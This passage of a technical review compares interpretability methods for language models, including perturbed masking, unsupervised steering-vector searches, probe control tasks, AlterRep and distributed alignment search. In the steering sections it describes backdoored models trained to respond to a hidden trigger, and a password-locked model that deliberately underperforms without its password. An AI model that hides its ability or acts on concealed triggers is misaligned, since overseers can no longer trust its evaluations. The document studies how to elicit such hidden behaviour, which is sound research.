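Rozner and Shain have released their code and data, and their whole filler-gap analysis took about seven hours on one GPU, so it would be easy to repeat exactly. An exact repeat would catch mistakes in the analysis, but it would not show whether "who" or the sentence templates affected the results. A more informative replication would use another autoregressive model and new sentences, with a learning rate chosen before looking at the classes. Kumon and Yanaka's more varied filler-gap sentences would be a good starting point.

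## Changing activations directly from a single prompt

Perturbation can show that two sentences share something in a model, but not at which layer or in what form. Methods that don't change the weights can be more specific, and some also need only one sentence or prompt and no labels.

### Hiding words to recover a sentence's structure

The simplest of these methods changes only the input. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word in a sentence affects what the masked model BERT computes in place of every other word. To find the effect of "duck" on "quacks" in "A duck quacks", one would:

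1. Mask "quacks" and save the activations at its position.
2. Mask "duck" as well, and save the activations at the position of "quacks" again.
3. Take the distance between the two vectors.

impact of word j on word i = |hᵢ(i masked) − hᵢ(i and j masked)|

Here hᵢ is the activation vector at word i. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a matrix of impacts. A standard parsing algorithm then builds a tree from the strongest impacts, in which every word except the root depends on one other word, its head. These are the percentages of words that received the correct head:

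| Method | Newspaper sentences of up to 10 words | Sentences of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Every word depends on the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The large gap between trained and untrained BERT shows that training makes the impacts follow grammar to some extent. But the trees are only 7 to 9 points better than attaching each word to the next, even though Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct root, as they did for the baselines. The trees differ from the reference trees partly because of convention. For example, the method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", whereas the head in the reference trees is "Sunday". When scoring ignores the direction of the links, the lead over attaching each word to the next grows from 6.7 to 12.2 points on the longer sentences.

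The method did worse on larger units. It found 44.6% of noun phrases, compared with 25.0% for a baseline that always branches to the right, but only 51.9% of subordinate clauses, compared with the baseline's 68.8%. For links between the parts of a document, it did worse than attaching each part to the one before it.

Wu and colleagues reply that the scores are a lower bound and that BERT may have its own syntax, which needn't match a linguist's. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to test because the algorithm builds a tree from any matrix. They also tried the trees in a program that classifies opinions in reviews, where they worked about as well as trees from an ordinary parser. However, simple chains of words were at most 1.6 points worse, so the task hardly depends on good trees.

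Impact also depends on both grammar and word association, since "duck" would help predict "quacks" even if the two words had no grammatical link. The method finds relations between words in one sentence, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same structure in another.

### Searching for a vector that changes later layers

Mack and Turner's method, from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, intervenes on the activations themselves:

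1. Run the model on one prompt and save the activations at a late layer.
2. Add a random vector θ of length R to the residual stream at an early layer, at every position.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the late activations have moved.
4. Use gradient ascent to adjust θ so that they move further, keeping its length at R, and repeat until the movement stops growing.
5. Start again with a new random vector, and keep it perpendicular to those already found.

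The objective also allows for several prompts:

maximise Σ over prompts [ Σ over positions |Z(θ) − Z(0)|ᵖ ]^(1/q), with |θ| = R

Z(θ) is the late activation vector at one position when θ is added, and Z(0) is the vector without it. The exponent p determines whether a few large movements count for more than many moderate ones. For example, if one vector moves the activations at three positions by 3, 1 and 1, and another moves them by 2, 2 and 2, the totals with p = 2 are 11 and 12, so the second vector scores higher. With p = 4 they are 83 and 48, so the first scores higher. With a single prompt, q doesn't affect which vector is best, only how steep the search objective is.

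Many of the resulting vectors have no interesting effect on the model's text. Of 32 that Mack and Turner found on one prompt in Qwen-14B-Chat, most only reworded the model's usual answer, but one made the model treat unrelated questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, it explained how to do so in the game. The vector also damaged some of the model's knowledge of Minecraft. The altered model recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game, although the unaltered model answered correctly when the question mentioned Minecraft.

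### The arithmetic case

The clearest measured result comes from Qwen-1.8B, a small model without chat training. The task was to compute a × b, where a and b were each given as a sum, such as a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The prompt began with an example that gave the answer without any intermediate steps. The model copied this format and answered immediately, with 11% accuracy on problems with other numbers. Mack and Turner found 32 vectors using this one prompt. Seven of them made the model work step by step, and one of those seven raised accuracy on the other problems to 63%.

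The objective contains no arithmetic, so the ability to do the calculation must already have been in the weights. The vector may have activated a representation of step-by-step reasoning that the model also uses elsewhere, or it may only have disrupted the model's tendency to copy the example, so that a different tendency took over. Accuracy would rise in both cases, so the increase doesn't show which happened. The scoring was also lenient, because it accepted a correct result even if the model had first given a wrong one.

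A better test is to search for a behaviour known to be in the model. Mack and Turner trained models to do such arithmetic normally, but to say they loved cheese when both numbers in the first sum were 0. They searched using a prompt without those zeros, and at least one of 100 vectors still produced the cheese response. The method can therefore find learned behaviour that the prompt does not trigger. But it failed to find a subtler exception, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. Such an exception changes only a few symbols in the output, so a search for large changes could easily miss it. Many linguistic distinctions may be hard to find for the same reason.

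### Finding many vectors at once

*Deep causal transcoding*, a follow-up from late 2024, replaces the repeated searches with one small model of how changes at an early layer affect a later one:

predicted change = Σ αₖ [exp(vₖ · θ) − 1] uₖ

Each term links an input direction vₖ to an output direction uₖ, with strength αₖ. The more θ points along vₖ, the further the later activations move along uₖ. The input directions serve as steering vectors. Most experiments fit 512 terms at once over a span of ten layers. Eight to twelve prompts gave the best results. Fitting often takes about ten rounds, compared with 100 to 1,000 steps in the original method.

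The exponential matters because a linear version can find only perpendicular directions, and the model's own directions may not be perpendicular. On new prompts, the exponential version did better than the linear and quadratic ones. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) later used it as a baseline for controlling several attributes of a text.

The follow-up also tested the method on a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. The best vector raised the score without the password to 23%. Finding the vectors required no labels, but choosing the best one required 32 questions with known answers.

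*Deep causal transcoding* also cites a result that makes such vectors harder to interpret. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all made one small model write code. If so many unrelated directions have the same effect, finding one of them doesn't identify the model's representation of code. The model might have many representations of code, or many different inputs might lead to the same later state.

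### A cheaper linear version

For a very small vector, the search has an exact solution. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how fast each late activation changes with each early one. For a vector of length R in the direction v,

|Z(Rv) − Z(0)| ≈ R |Jv|

and the direction that makes this largest is the top right singular vector of J. When a reader suggested a similar shortcut in 2024, Mack replied that he had tried a close equivalent on Qwen-1.8B and that it produced nothing interesting at any size.

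*Power Steering*, posted in March 2026, reports better results with newer models. Its method finds the top twelve directions for a pair of layers using about 15 forward passes, which makes it practical to try every pair in a model. The conference version, Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compares this method with Mack and Turner's on seven sets of questions about AI risk. The two performed about equally when scored by the probabilities of the answers, and Mack and Turner's had a modest advantage in generated text. Both steered more strongly than contrastive vectors, which are differences between the average activations for two labelled groups of prompts.

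The post also repeats the arithmetic experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. Picking the best of so many inflates the result, but the vector did well in a later evaluation too. These are percentages correct, with each vector named by its source and target layers:

| Vector | Problems like the original | Two-digit addition | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
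|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 96.0 | 79.0 |
| 7→25 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 68.0 |
| 9→18 | 82.5 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 54.0 |

The unaltered model gets 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so it could already do the arithmetic and, judging by the word problems, reason in steps. The vectors improve results on one format but worsen them on hard word problems, though the post suggests that a badly chosen vector magnitude may explain the losses.

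To check whether the unaltered model uses these directions, *Power Steering* then measures how strongly the model's activations at the last token project onto each vector, relative to random vectors. For the 7→25 vector, the ratio was 3.68 on the original kind of problem, about 2.7 on hard word problems and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics. The direction therefore seems to have some connection with arithmetic.

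However, the ratio was highest on the problems the unaltered model nearly always gets wrong. A strong projection therefore doesn't mean the model is reasoning step by step, and the direction may have more to do with arithmetic or its notation. The measure also ignores sign, so the model's own activations could point the opposite way from the vector. For the 9→18 vector, which helped about as much, the ratio was 5.37 on problems without mathematics and 2.18 on the original kind of problem.

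### Whether the activations are ones the model could reach

The main objection to these methods is that the search may push activations into states that no text produces. The vector would then show what the model can be made to do, but not how it normally works. This is a serious problem for claims about the categories a model has formed, though it might not matter to someone looking for hidden behaviour.

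The objection is correct in a strict sense. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation for some other prompt is zero. This holds for random vectors and for differences between averages, and even a vector designed to produce a match fails at the next position. But even a tiny, harmless change to an activation would almost certainly produce one that matches no prompt, because there are finitely many prompts of limited length and activations can vary continuously. How far the steered activations are from natural ones, and whether later layers process them differently, matter more than exact equality.

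*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares whole sets of altered and natural activations. Three common methods, including mean differences and DAS, produced sets that differed from natural activations more than two natural sets differed from each other, so unnatural activations are not limited to unsupervised vectors. The sets differed this much even when the interventions changed behaviour as intended, so changing the output successfully is not evidence that the activations were natural.

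Moving in a straight line may be part of the cause. Suppose a model's activations for the days of the week lie on a circle. A straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle, where no day's activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes fitting a curve or surface to natural activations and moving along it instead. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two approaches on activations that track the mean of a distribution of numbers. Straight-line steering tended to push the model's predictions well outside the target distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it. But fitting the curve requires many prompts with known values, so this method loses the advantage of using one unlabelled prompt.

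### How outputs respond to growing perturbations

To see how GPT-2 small responds to unusual activations, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually rotated natural activations at an early layer in random directions, keeping their length the same. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a pattern they call an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, the output changed immediately.

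*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found similar regions by moving between the activations of different prompts. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size, so the plateaus are learned. The plateaus may explain why, in Mack and Turner's experiments, random vectors as long as the successful ones usually did little more than reword the output.

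Error correction may explain this. If a model stores many features in overlapping directions, each feature interferes slightly with others, and the model has to suppress that interference. A random push resembles interference because it spreads a little over many features, whereas a push along one real feature is concentrated and should overcome the suppression sooner.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving one text's activations towards those of another, and at first found the expected earlier response. Heimersheim later doubted the result because the choice of random baseline might explain much of it. They had already found that random directions that ignore how real activations vary have much less effect than ones that match this variation, so almost any vector seems to have an unusually large effect compared with the first kind.

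*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the same basic test to candidate feature directions. It rotates activations at layer 2, measures the response at the second-to-last layer and takes the median over 30 short texts. Experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B compared random directions with contrastive ones, such as the direction from English prompts to their Mandarin translations. The contrastive directions had an effect at much smaller rotation angles, even though the random ones were differences between real texts. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, behaved much like random ones.

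These results make it more plausible that sensitive directions have some meaning for the model. But they show only that directions with a known meaning tend to be sensitive, so some sensitive directions may still have no meaning. Mack and Turner's search selects vectors for sensitivity, so the sensitivity of the vectors it finds isn't further evidence that they have a meaning. To get such evidence, a researcher could build a contrastive direction for the behaviour that a vector produces and check whether the two point the same way. This would require labels, but only after the search.

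### Choosing the size and the layers

Mack and Turner suggest adding the vector at about layer 8, measuring its effect about eight layers before the end, and trying vector lengths between 0.1 and 10. A wide gap between the two layers gives the model more layers in which to suppress unimportant changes. *Deep causal transcoding* still got good results with a gap of only ten layers in a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers.

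No single vector length works at every layer, because activations grow as they pass through a model. In Qwen3-8B, *Power Steering* found MLP outputs of length 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Adding a vector of length 10 made the text incoherent in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Setting the vector's length to 0.35 times the residual stream's length at each layer gave more consistent results.

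*Deep causal transcoding* chooses the vector's length by how nonlinear the model's response is, using the same threshold for every model. This usually worked, but in one model the vector had no useful effect until it was four times as long. The length could also be based on the distance between two natural activations. In one condition, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scales the vector to the distance between the activations for a correct prompt and a shuffled one. An effect that appears only when the vector is much longer than this distance is more likely to depend on unnatural activations.

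| Sign of a bad choice | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The output is only reworded | The vector is too short, or the layer too late | A longer vector or an earlier layer |
| The text is repetitive or incoherent | The vector is too long for its layer | A length relative to the activations at that layer |
| Word probabilities change a lot but the answer doesn't | The vector affects formatting or a single token | Reading the text instead of relying on the score |
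| A vector from the linear method does nothing | It may have the wrong sign | Adding its negative |

Even a well-chosen vector doesn't work every time. In *Power Steering*'s tests on multiple-choice questions, all the methods moved the typical answer in the intended direction but left many individual answers on the wrong side. At large vector sizes, the unsupervised vectors also made the model more likely to choose no answer, but the contrastive vector did not. Sometimes the effect disappeared when the model always picked its most probable next token instead of sampling. A few striking examples of generated text are therefore weak evidence. It is better to report the whole distribution of effects on new prompts, including failures.

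### What they have found about linguistic categories

These vector searches have revealed very little about linguistic categories. They have changed a text's topic, style, format and reasoning. The closest to a linguistic result is from Mack and Turner's weight-changing variant, which made a model reason about arithmetic in Portuguese. The model did this consistently on other problems, but made mistakes that depended on the numbers. This suggests that the model can switch language as a whole, but doesn't show whether it has categories for anything within a language. None of these searches has tested word senses, word endings or filler-gap sentences. Perturbed masking remains the most direct evidence about syntax from this group of methods.

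The objective is probably one reason, because a change of topic affects nearly every later word, while a change in the sense of "duck" may affect only a few. A fairer test would add the vector only at "duck" and measure the change only at the words after it. A researcher could search for vectors on "The duck swam across the pond and" and see whether any makes words about food more likely. If one did, the researcher could add it to new sentences about ducks, chickens and lambs, all of which can be either animals or food. An effect on all three words would suggest a general distinction between animals and food, while an effect on "duck" alone would suggest something specific to that word. Random vectors that match the natural variation in activations would be the control.

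## What supervised probes and learned alignments can establish by comparison

A researcher who already has a category in mind can use labels to look for it directly, without waiting for an unlabelled search to find it. Labels also make it possible to test for a single property at a single layer and compare several hypotheses about how the model handles it. But supervised probes and learned alignments can create the structure they are meant to detect, so their scores mean little without controls.

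### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. The experiment used newspaper sentences and ELMo, an LSTM language model. The probe received the activations for one word and had to choose its part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones. If "duck" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

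selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the largest can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, a large probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones (93.0 against 92.3).

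Selectivity can also change which layer looks important. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although other tests had suggested that the probe was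 the best. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This doubt seems right, since the random tag depends only on the word, which a model's activations usually identify. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat low selectivity as inconclusive, not as evidence that the property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs no tuning for selectivity. It measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted with the probe's help, so a probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse.

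A more useful control tests for one specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

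A researcher could apply the same idea to word senses by shuffling the labels for "duck" only among sentences on the same topic. A probe relying on "pond" or "sauce" would then do equally well with the real and the shuffled labels. This requires sentences in which the topic suggests one sense but the word has another, such as one about a chef who keeps ducks as pets.

### Turning a probe into an intervention

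Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, which uses probes to change what the activations encode about a property, and tested whether BERT tracks where a relative clause ends. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause and should agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would be more likely to make it agree with "officers".

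AlterRep works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside it.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses, train another on what remains, and continue until there are eight perpendicular directions.
3. Split the activation vector at the missing verb into its components along these directions and a remainder.
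4. Give every component the sign that means "inside" or the sign that means "outside", and enlarge it.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If each direction w has length 1 and points towards "inside", the two altered vectors are

h(inside) = remainder + α Σ |w · h| w

h(outside) = remainder − α Σ |w · h| w

Ravfogel and colleagues set α to 4. A component of −0.5, which correctly marks the verb as outside the clause, becomes 2 in the first vector and −2 in the second.

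Before the intervention, BERT-base gave the wrong verb a probability of 8% on average. Making the verb look as if it were inside the relative clause raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing it further outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but by up to 16 in sentences BERT had originally got wrong. The probability didn't change significantly where both nouns were singular or both plural, or where the sentence had no relative clause. Ten random sets of eight directions didn't produce this pattern.

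This is good evidence because Ravfogel and colleagues tested for an effect that the method had no opportunity to learn in training. They trained the classifiers to detect clause membership in past-tense sentences, which contain little sign of whether a verb is singular or plural, and then tested agreement. The directions also carried over between kinds of relative clause, though with smaller effects, which suggests that BERT's representation of the boundary is partly shared across them.

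The experiment also shows that a probe can be misleading about where a model uses information. Classifiers could detect clause membership in every layer of BERT-base, but the intervention had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding that the model doesn't use the information in the other layers, because a linear change may not persist through the non-linear layers that follow.

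*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) addresses a related weakness. Earlier work had removed all linearly readable information about a property from BERT's early layers, but it reappeared in later ones, probably because BERT also encoded it non-linearly. The paper's method instead uses the gradient of a probe's output to change the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction changes. It works with any differentiable probe, linear or not. But small changes like these are also a standard way to cause a classifier to make errors, so they may change the probe's prediction without changing what the model represents.

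### How DAS learns an alignment

AlterRep learns its directions from labels for the property, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from their effect on the output. This makes DAS more powerful but also harder to trust.

A tiny network described by Geiger and colleagues shows why there is something to learn. Its two inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only when both are true. It has two hidden units,

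h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Suppose that a researcher thinks it stores the two inputs separately. If one runs it on (false, true) but replaces the stored first input with the one from (true, true), it should answer "true". Swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the hypothesis seems wrong. But rotating the two hidden units by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. If one swaps the first of these and rotates back, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true". The hypothesis was correct, and the researcher had been looking along the wrong axes.

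In a language model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS searches for it:

1. Choose a layer, a position and a number of coordinates, k, for the variable in the hypothesis.
2. Run the model on a base text b and a source text s, and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotate back, and let the model finish.
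4. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts, and adjust R to bring them closer.

The training objective is

minimise over R: Σ over pairs (b, s) of −log p(predicted answer | b, with k coordinates from s)

R can rotate the axes but not stretch them, so it preserves lengths and angles. The version described earlier for grammatical sentence pairs is the case k = 1, which uses only one direction. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

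DAS can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In up to 100% of cases, swaps in the first layer agreed with the hypothesis that the network computes "equal" or "unequal" for each pair. Searching for suitable groups of single units reached only 60%. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first item and leaves the rest of the computation until later, scored about 50%, which is chance. These scores may be somewhat too high because they were measured on the pairs used to train R.

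A second experiment examined how a relation is encoded. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". Swapping it worked every time. But another learned rotation split the subspace into two parts that carried the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the pair of words, with no separate representation of their relation. The same split failed on the network for equal pairs, which suggests that its representation of equality was abstract. Perturbation has no comparable way to split a representation into parts.

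### Results in random models and on arbitrary outputs

The usual evidence against DAS is that it finds effects in models with random weights, where there should be nothing to find. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the source that later papers cite most for this, is weaker evidence against DAS than those citations suggest. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, to say "yes" if a price fell between two limits and "no" otherwise, and used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The hypothesis that Alpaca checks the price against each limit scored 86%, close to Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. Two hypotheses involving the midpoint or the whole price range scored 70% and 72%.

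DAS scored between 0% and 69% on the first layer of a randomly initialised model of the same design, where always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. It could make the random model output "yes" or "no", but not the right one for each input. It could also make the model output "dog" and "give".

Held-out tests clearly separated Alpaca from the random model. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy in Alpaca was 94% with the old limits and 95% with the new ones. It was still 83% when the instructions asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", or when irrelevant text came first. In the random model, accuracy fell to 0% on all these checks, and also on a second model with different random weights. A high score on the training format is therefore weak evidence by itself, and much stronger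 if it holds on new formats. The DAS direction for filler-gap sentences did not meet this standard, because it failed on new vocabulary and a new template.

Arora and colleagues made the "dog" and "give" test into a routine control. On 29 grammatical tasks, they compared the effect of a swap on the real next words with its effect when DAS had to produce arbitrary words instead. Where the subject calls for "he" or "she", the control version calls for "dog" or "give". Selectivity is the difference between the two effects, both measured as log odds-ratios. These are averages over all the tasks for Pythia models of three sizes:

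| Source of the direction | Effect, 1.4B | Selectivity, 160M | Selectivity, 1.4B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.58 | 2.93 | 2.99 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.48 | 3.27 | 4.08 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.06 | 2.34 | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| Principal component (no labels) | 1.96 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of its lead disappears after the control. It is less selective than a probe in all six models with at least 160 million weights, and less selective than the difference between averages in the three largest. Rozner and Shain describe DAS as less selective on average than methods that don't optimise for the effect. At the model size they use, 1.4 billion weights, this is true of the probe and the difference between averages, but not of the principal component, which is less selective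 than DAS at every size.

The control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's design in that it changes the output words but keeps the classes, so the "he" sentences are still grouped together, as are the "she" sentences. A direction that maps this distinction to "dog" and "give" would count against DAS even though the model represents the distinction. Low selectivity here shows that DAS can connect a distinction to outputs the model would never normally produce, not that DAS invented the distinction.

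### Whether a successful swap can be an illusion

A swap may also work through a part of the model that normally does nothing. This is the subject of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, who call the result an interpretability illusion and report it in two realistic settings. Their toy example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are x, 0 and x, and

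output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose a researcher gives the model an input of 1 but replaces the component along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 with its value for an input of 5. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap has worked perfectly, although unit 3 has not changed. The whole effect came through unit 2, which is 0 for every real input.

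Makelov and colleagues therefore propose a test, which is to remove the part of the direction to which the next layer's weights don't respond and check whether the swap still works. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies it to unit 3, which both sides accept as genuine. The output after the swap drops from 5 to 1.8, so a correct explanation fails the test. The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction, which is better than the genuine one. Rescaling what remains of each direction to length 1, as the original code does, brings both outputs back to 5, so in this example the test doesn't correctly distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

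The reply also disputes the evidence from a real model, GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap shifted the scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS had failed to find anything in those layers, so there was no convincing explanation to call an illusion.

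The reply weakens the test more than it weakens the worry behind it. Wu and colleagues regard the toy result as a fact about distributed representations, and they are right that the network could produce the output in this way. But a linguist wants to know whether it normally does, and unit 2 never varies on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that DAS tends to produce unnatural activations, which makes this a practical concern. It would help to check how much natural activations vary in the part of the direction that produces the effect.

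### The non-linear representation dilemma

Because R is a rotation, ordinary DAS can find only variables that occupy flat subspaces. Some information in language models is not encoded that way, so one might replace R with a more flexible invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this can make the method worthless, because an unrestricted function can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof requires two fairly weak conditions: different inputs must produce different activations, and the activations must be able to produce every possible output.

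This is roughly because the function can act as a lookup table. If every input produces distinct activations, the table can map them to the value the algorithm would have computed at that point. After a swap, it can supply activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The alignment is perfect even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm, because the algorithm is in the table.

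The experiments show that this can happen with functions researchers can actually train. On the task with two pairs of items, flexible functions reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights, and the differences between layers that Geiger and colleagues had found disappeared. On the task with Mary and John, flexible functions reached 100% accuracy in a randomly initialised language model. They also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

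Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. A restricted function may miss real structure, an unrestricted one finds structure everywhere, and there is no principled point in between. Their results suggest a partial solution, since models further along in training needed less complex functions for a perfect alignment. A researcher could report the simplest function that works and compare it with the simplest one for a random model, much as researchers use description length to evaluate probes. This comparison would not establish how simple the function needs to be.

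Restricting the function doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes DAS as part of a strategy that first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Sutter and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that many algorithms can fit the same network. Finding the proposed algorithm therefore supports it only over the alternatives the researcher also tested.

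Rozner and Shain present perturbation as an escape from the dilemma. In one respect it is, because it uses no function from activations to categories that could be too weak or too strong. It still makes assumptions through the choice of optimiser, number of steps and sentences.

### The four methods compared

None of these methods directly shows a model using a category in an unmodified run. Probes don't change the run, but they don't measure any effect on the output. The other methods measure an effect by changing the weights or activations, so the researcher has to argue that the unmodified model works the same way.

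| | Supervised probe | DAS | One-example perturbation | Vector search from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Yes, if the probe beats good controls | Yes, if the swap works on held-out texts and beats good controls | Indirectly, if transfer follows the category and not shared words or topic | Not shown, because the vector need not match anything that a text produces |
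| Does the unmodified model use it? | Not shown | Likely, if the swapped activations are close to natural ones | Likely, if training steps are small and controls rule out other links | Not shown without a further test on natural activations |
| Do its cases share a response to training? | Not shown | Not shown, though swaps can test sharing in processing | Yes, this is what transfer measures | Not shown |
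| Where is it? | Layers and positions where a classifier can read it | A layer, a position and a subspace | Not shown | A layer and direction that affect the output |
| Can one steer with it? | Only by building an intervention on it, such as AlterRep | Yes, towards the outputs used in training | Not selectively, since training changes many weights | Often, but the researcher learns the effect afterwards |
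| What does the researcher supply? | Labels and a type of probe | Text pairs, predicted outputs, a layer and a position | A wrong example, test sentences, controls and training settings | A prompt, two layers and a vector length |

Perturbation shows that sentences share a response to training, but not where or how the model encodes what they share. One model might encode the animal sense of "duck" in a single direction at layer 4, while another spreads it over ten layers in a form that no linear method could find, and both could produce the same transfer matrix. The difference may not matter to a linguist who wants to know whether a learner generalises from one case to another. But someone who wants to remove or control the category needs to know its location, so a probe or DAS is the better place to start.

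Even without labels, the researcher still chooses the examples and controls. Rozner and Shain say that the choice of remappings "is left to the experimenter" and that conclusions are only as strong as the design. Training on [taller → tall] already singles out a suffix, and testing only sentences about ducks as animals, food and actions can't show whether the model groups them by tense. Even a perfect match between transfer and a category supports that category only over the alternatives that the test sentences could have revealed.

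Training without labels does make it simple to check whether a result is due to chance. A flexible probe can learn random labels, so Hewitt and Liang had to train a second probe to measure how well it does so. Here, the transfer matrix is complete before any labels are used, so random labels can't influence it. A researcher can shuffle the class labels a thousand times, recompute the AUC each time, and count how often it reaches the real score, with no further training. This can rule out chance, but not a confound such as topic, which would still be correlated with the real labels.

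Researchers can also use one method to test another. Suppose that a probe finds a direction for the animal sense of "duck" at layer 8, and that AlterRep confirms its effect on the output. The researcher could repeat the perturbation with that direction removed from the activations during both the training step and the test. If transfer between animal sentences fell much further than it does after removing a random direction with similar natural variation, that would connect the direction at layer 8 to the sentences' shared response to training. If transfer stayed the same, the model might have a second copy of the information elsewhere.
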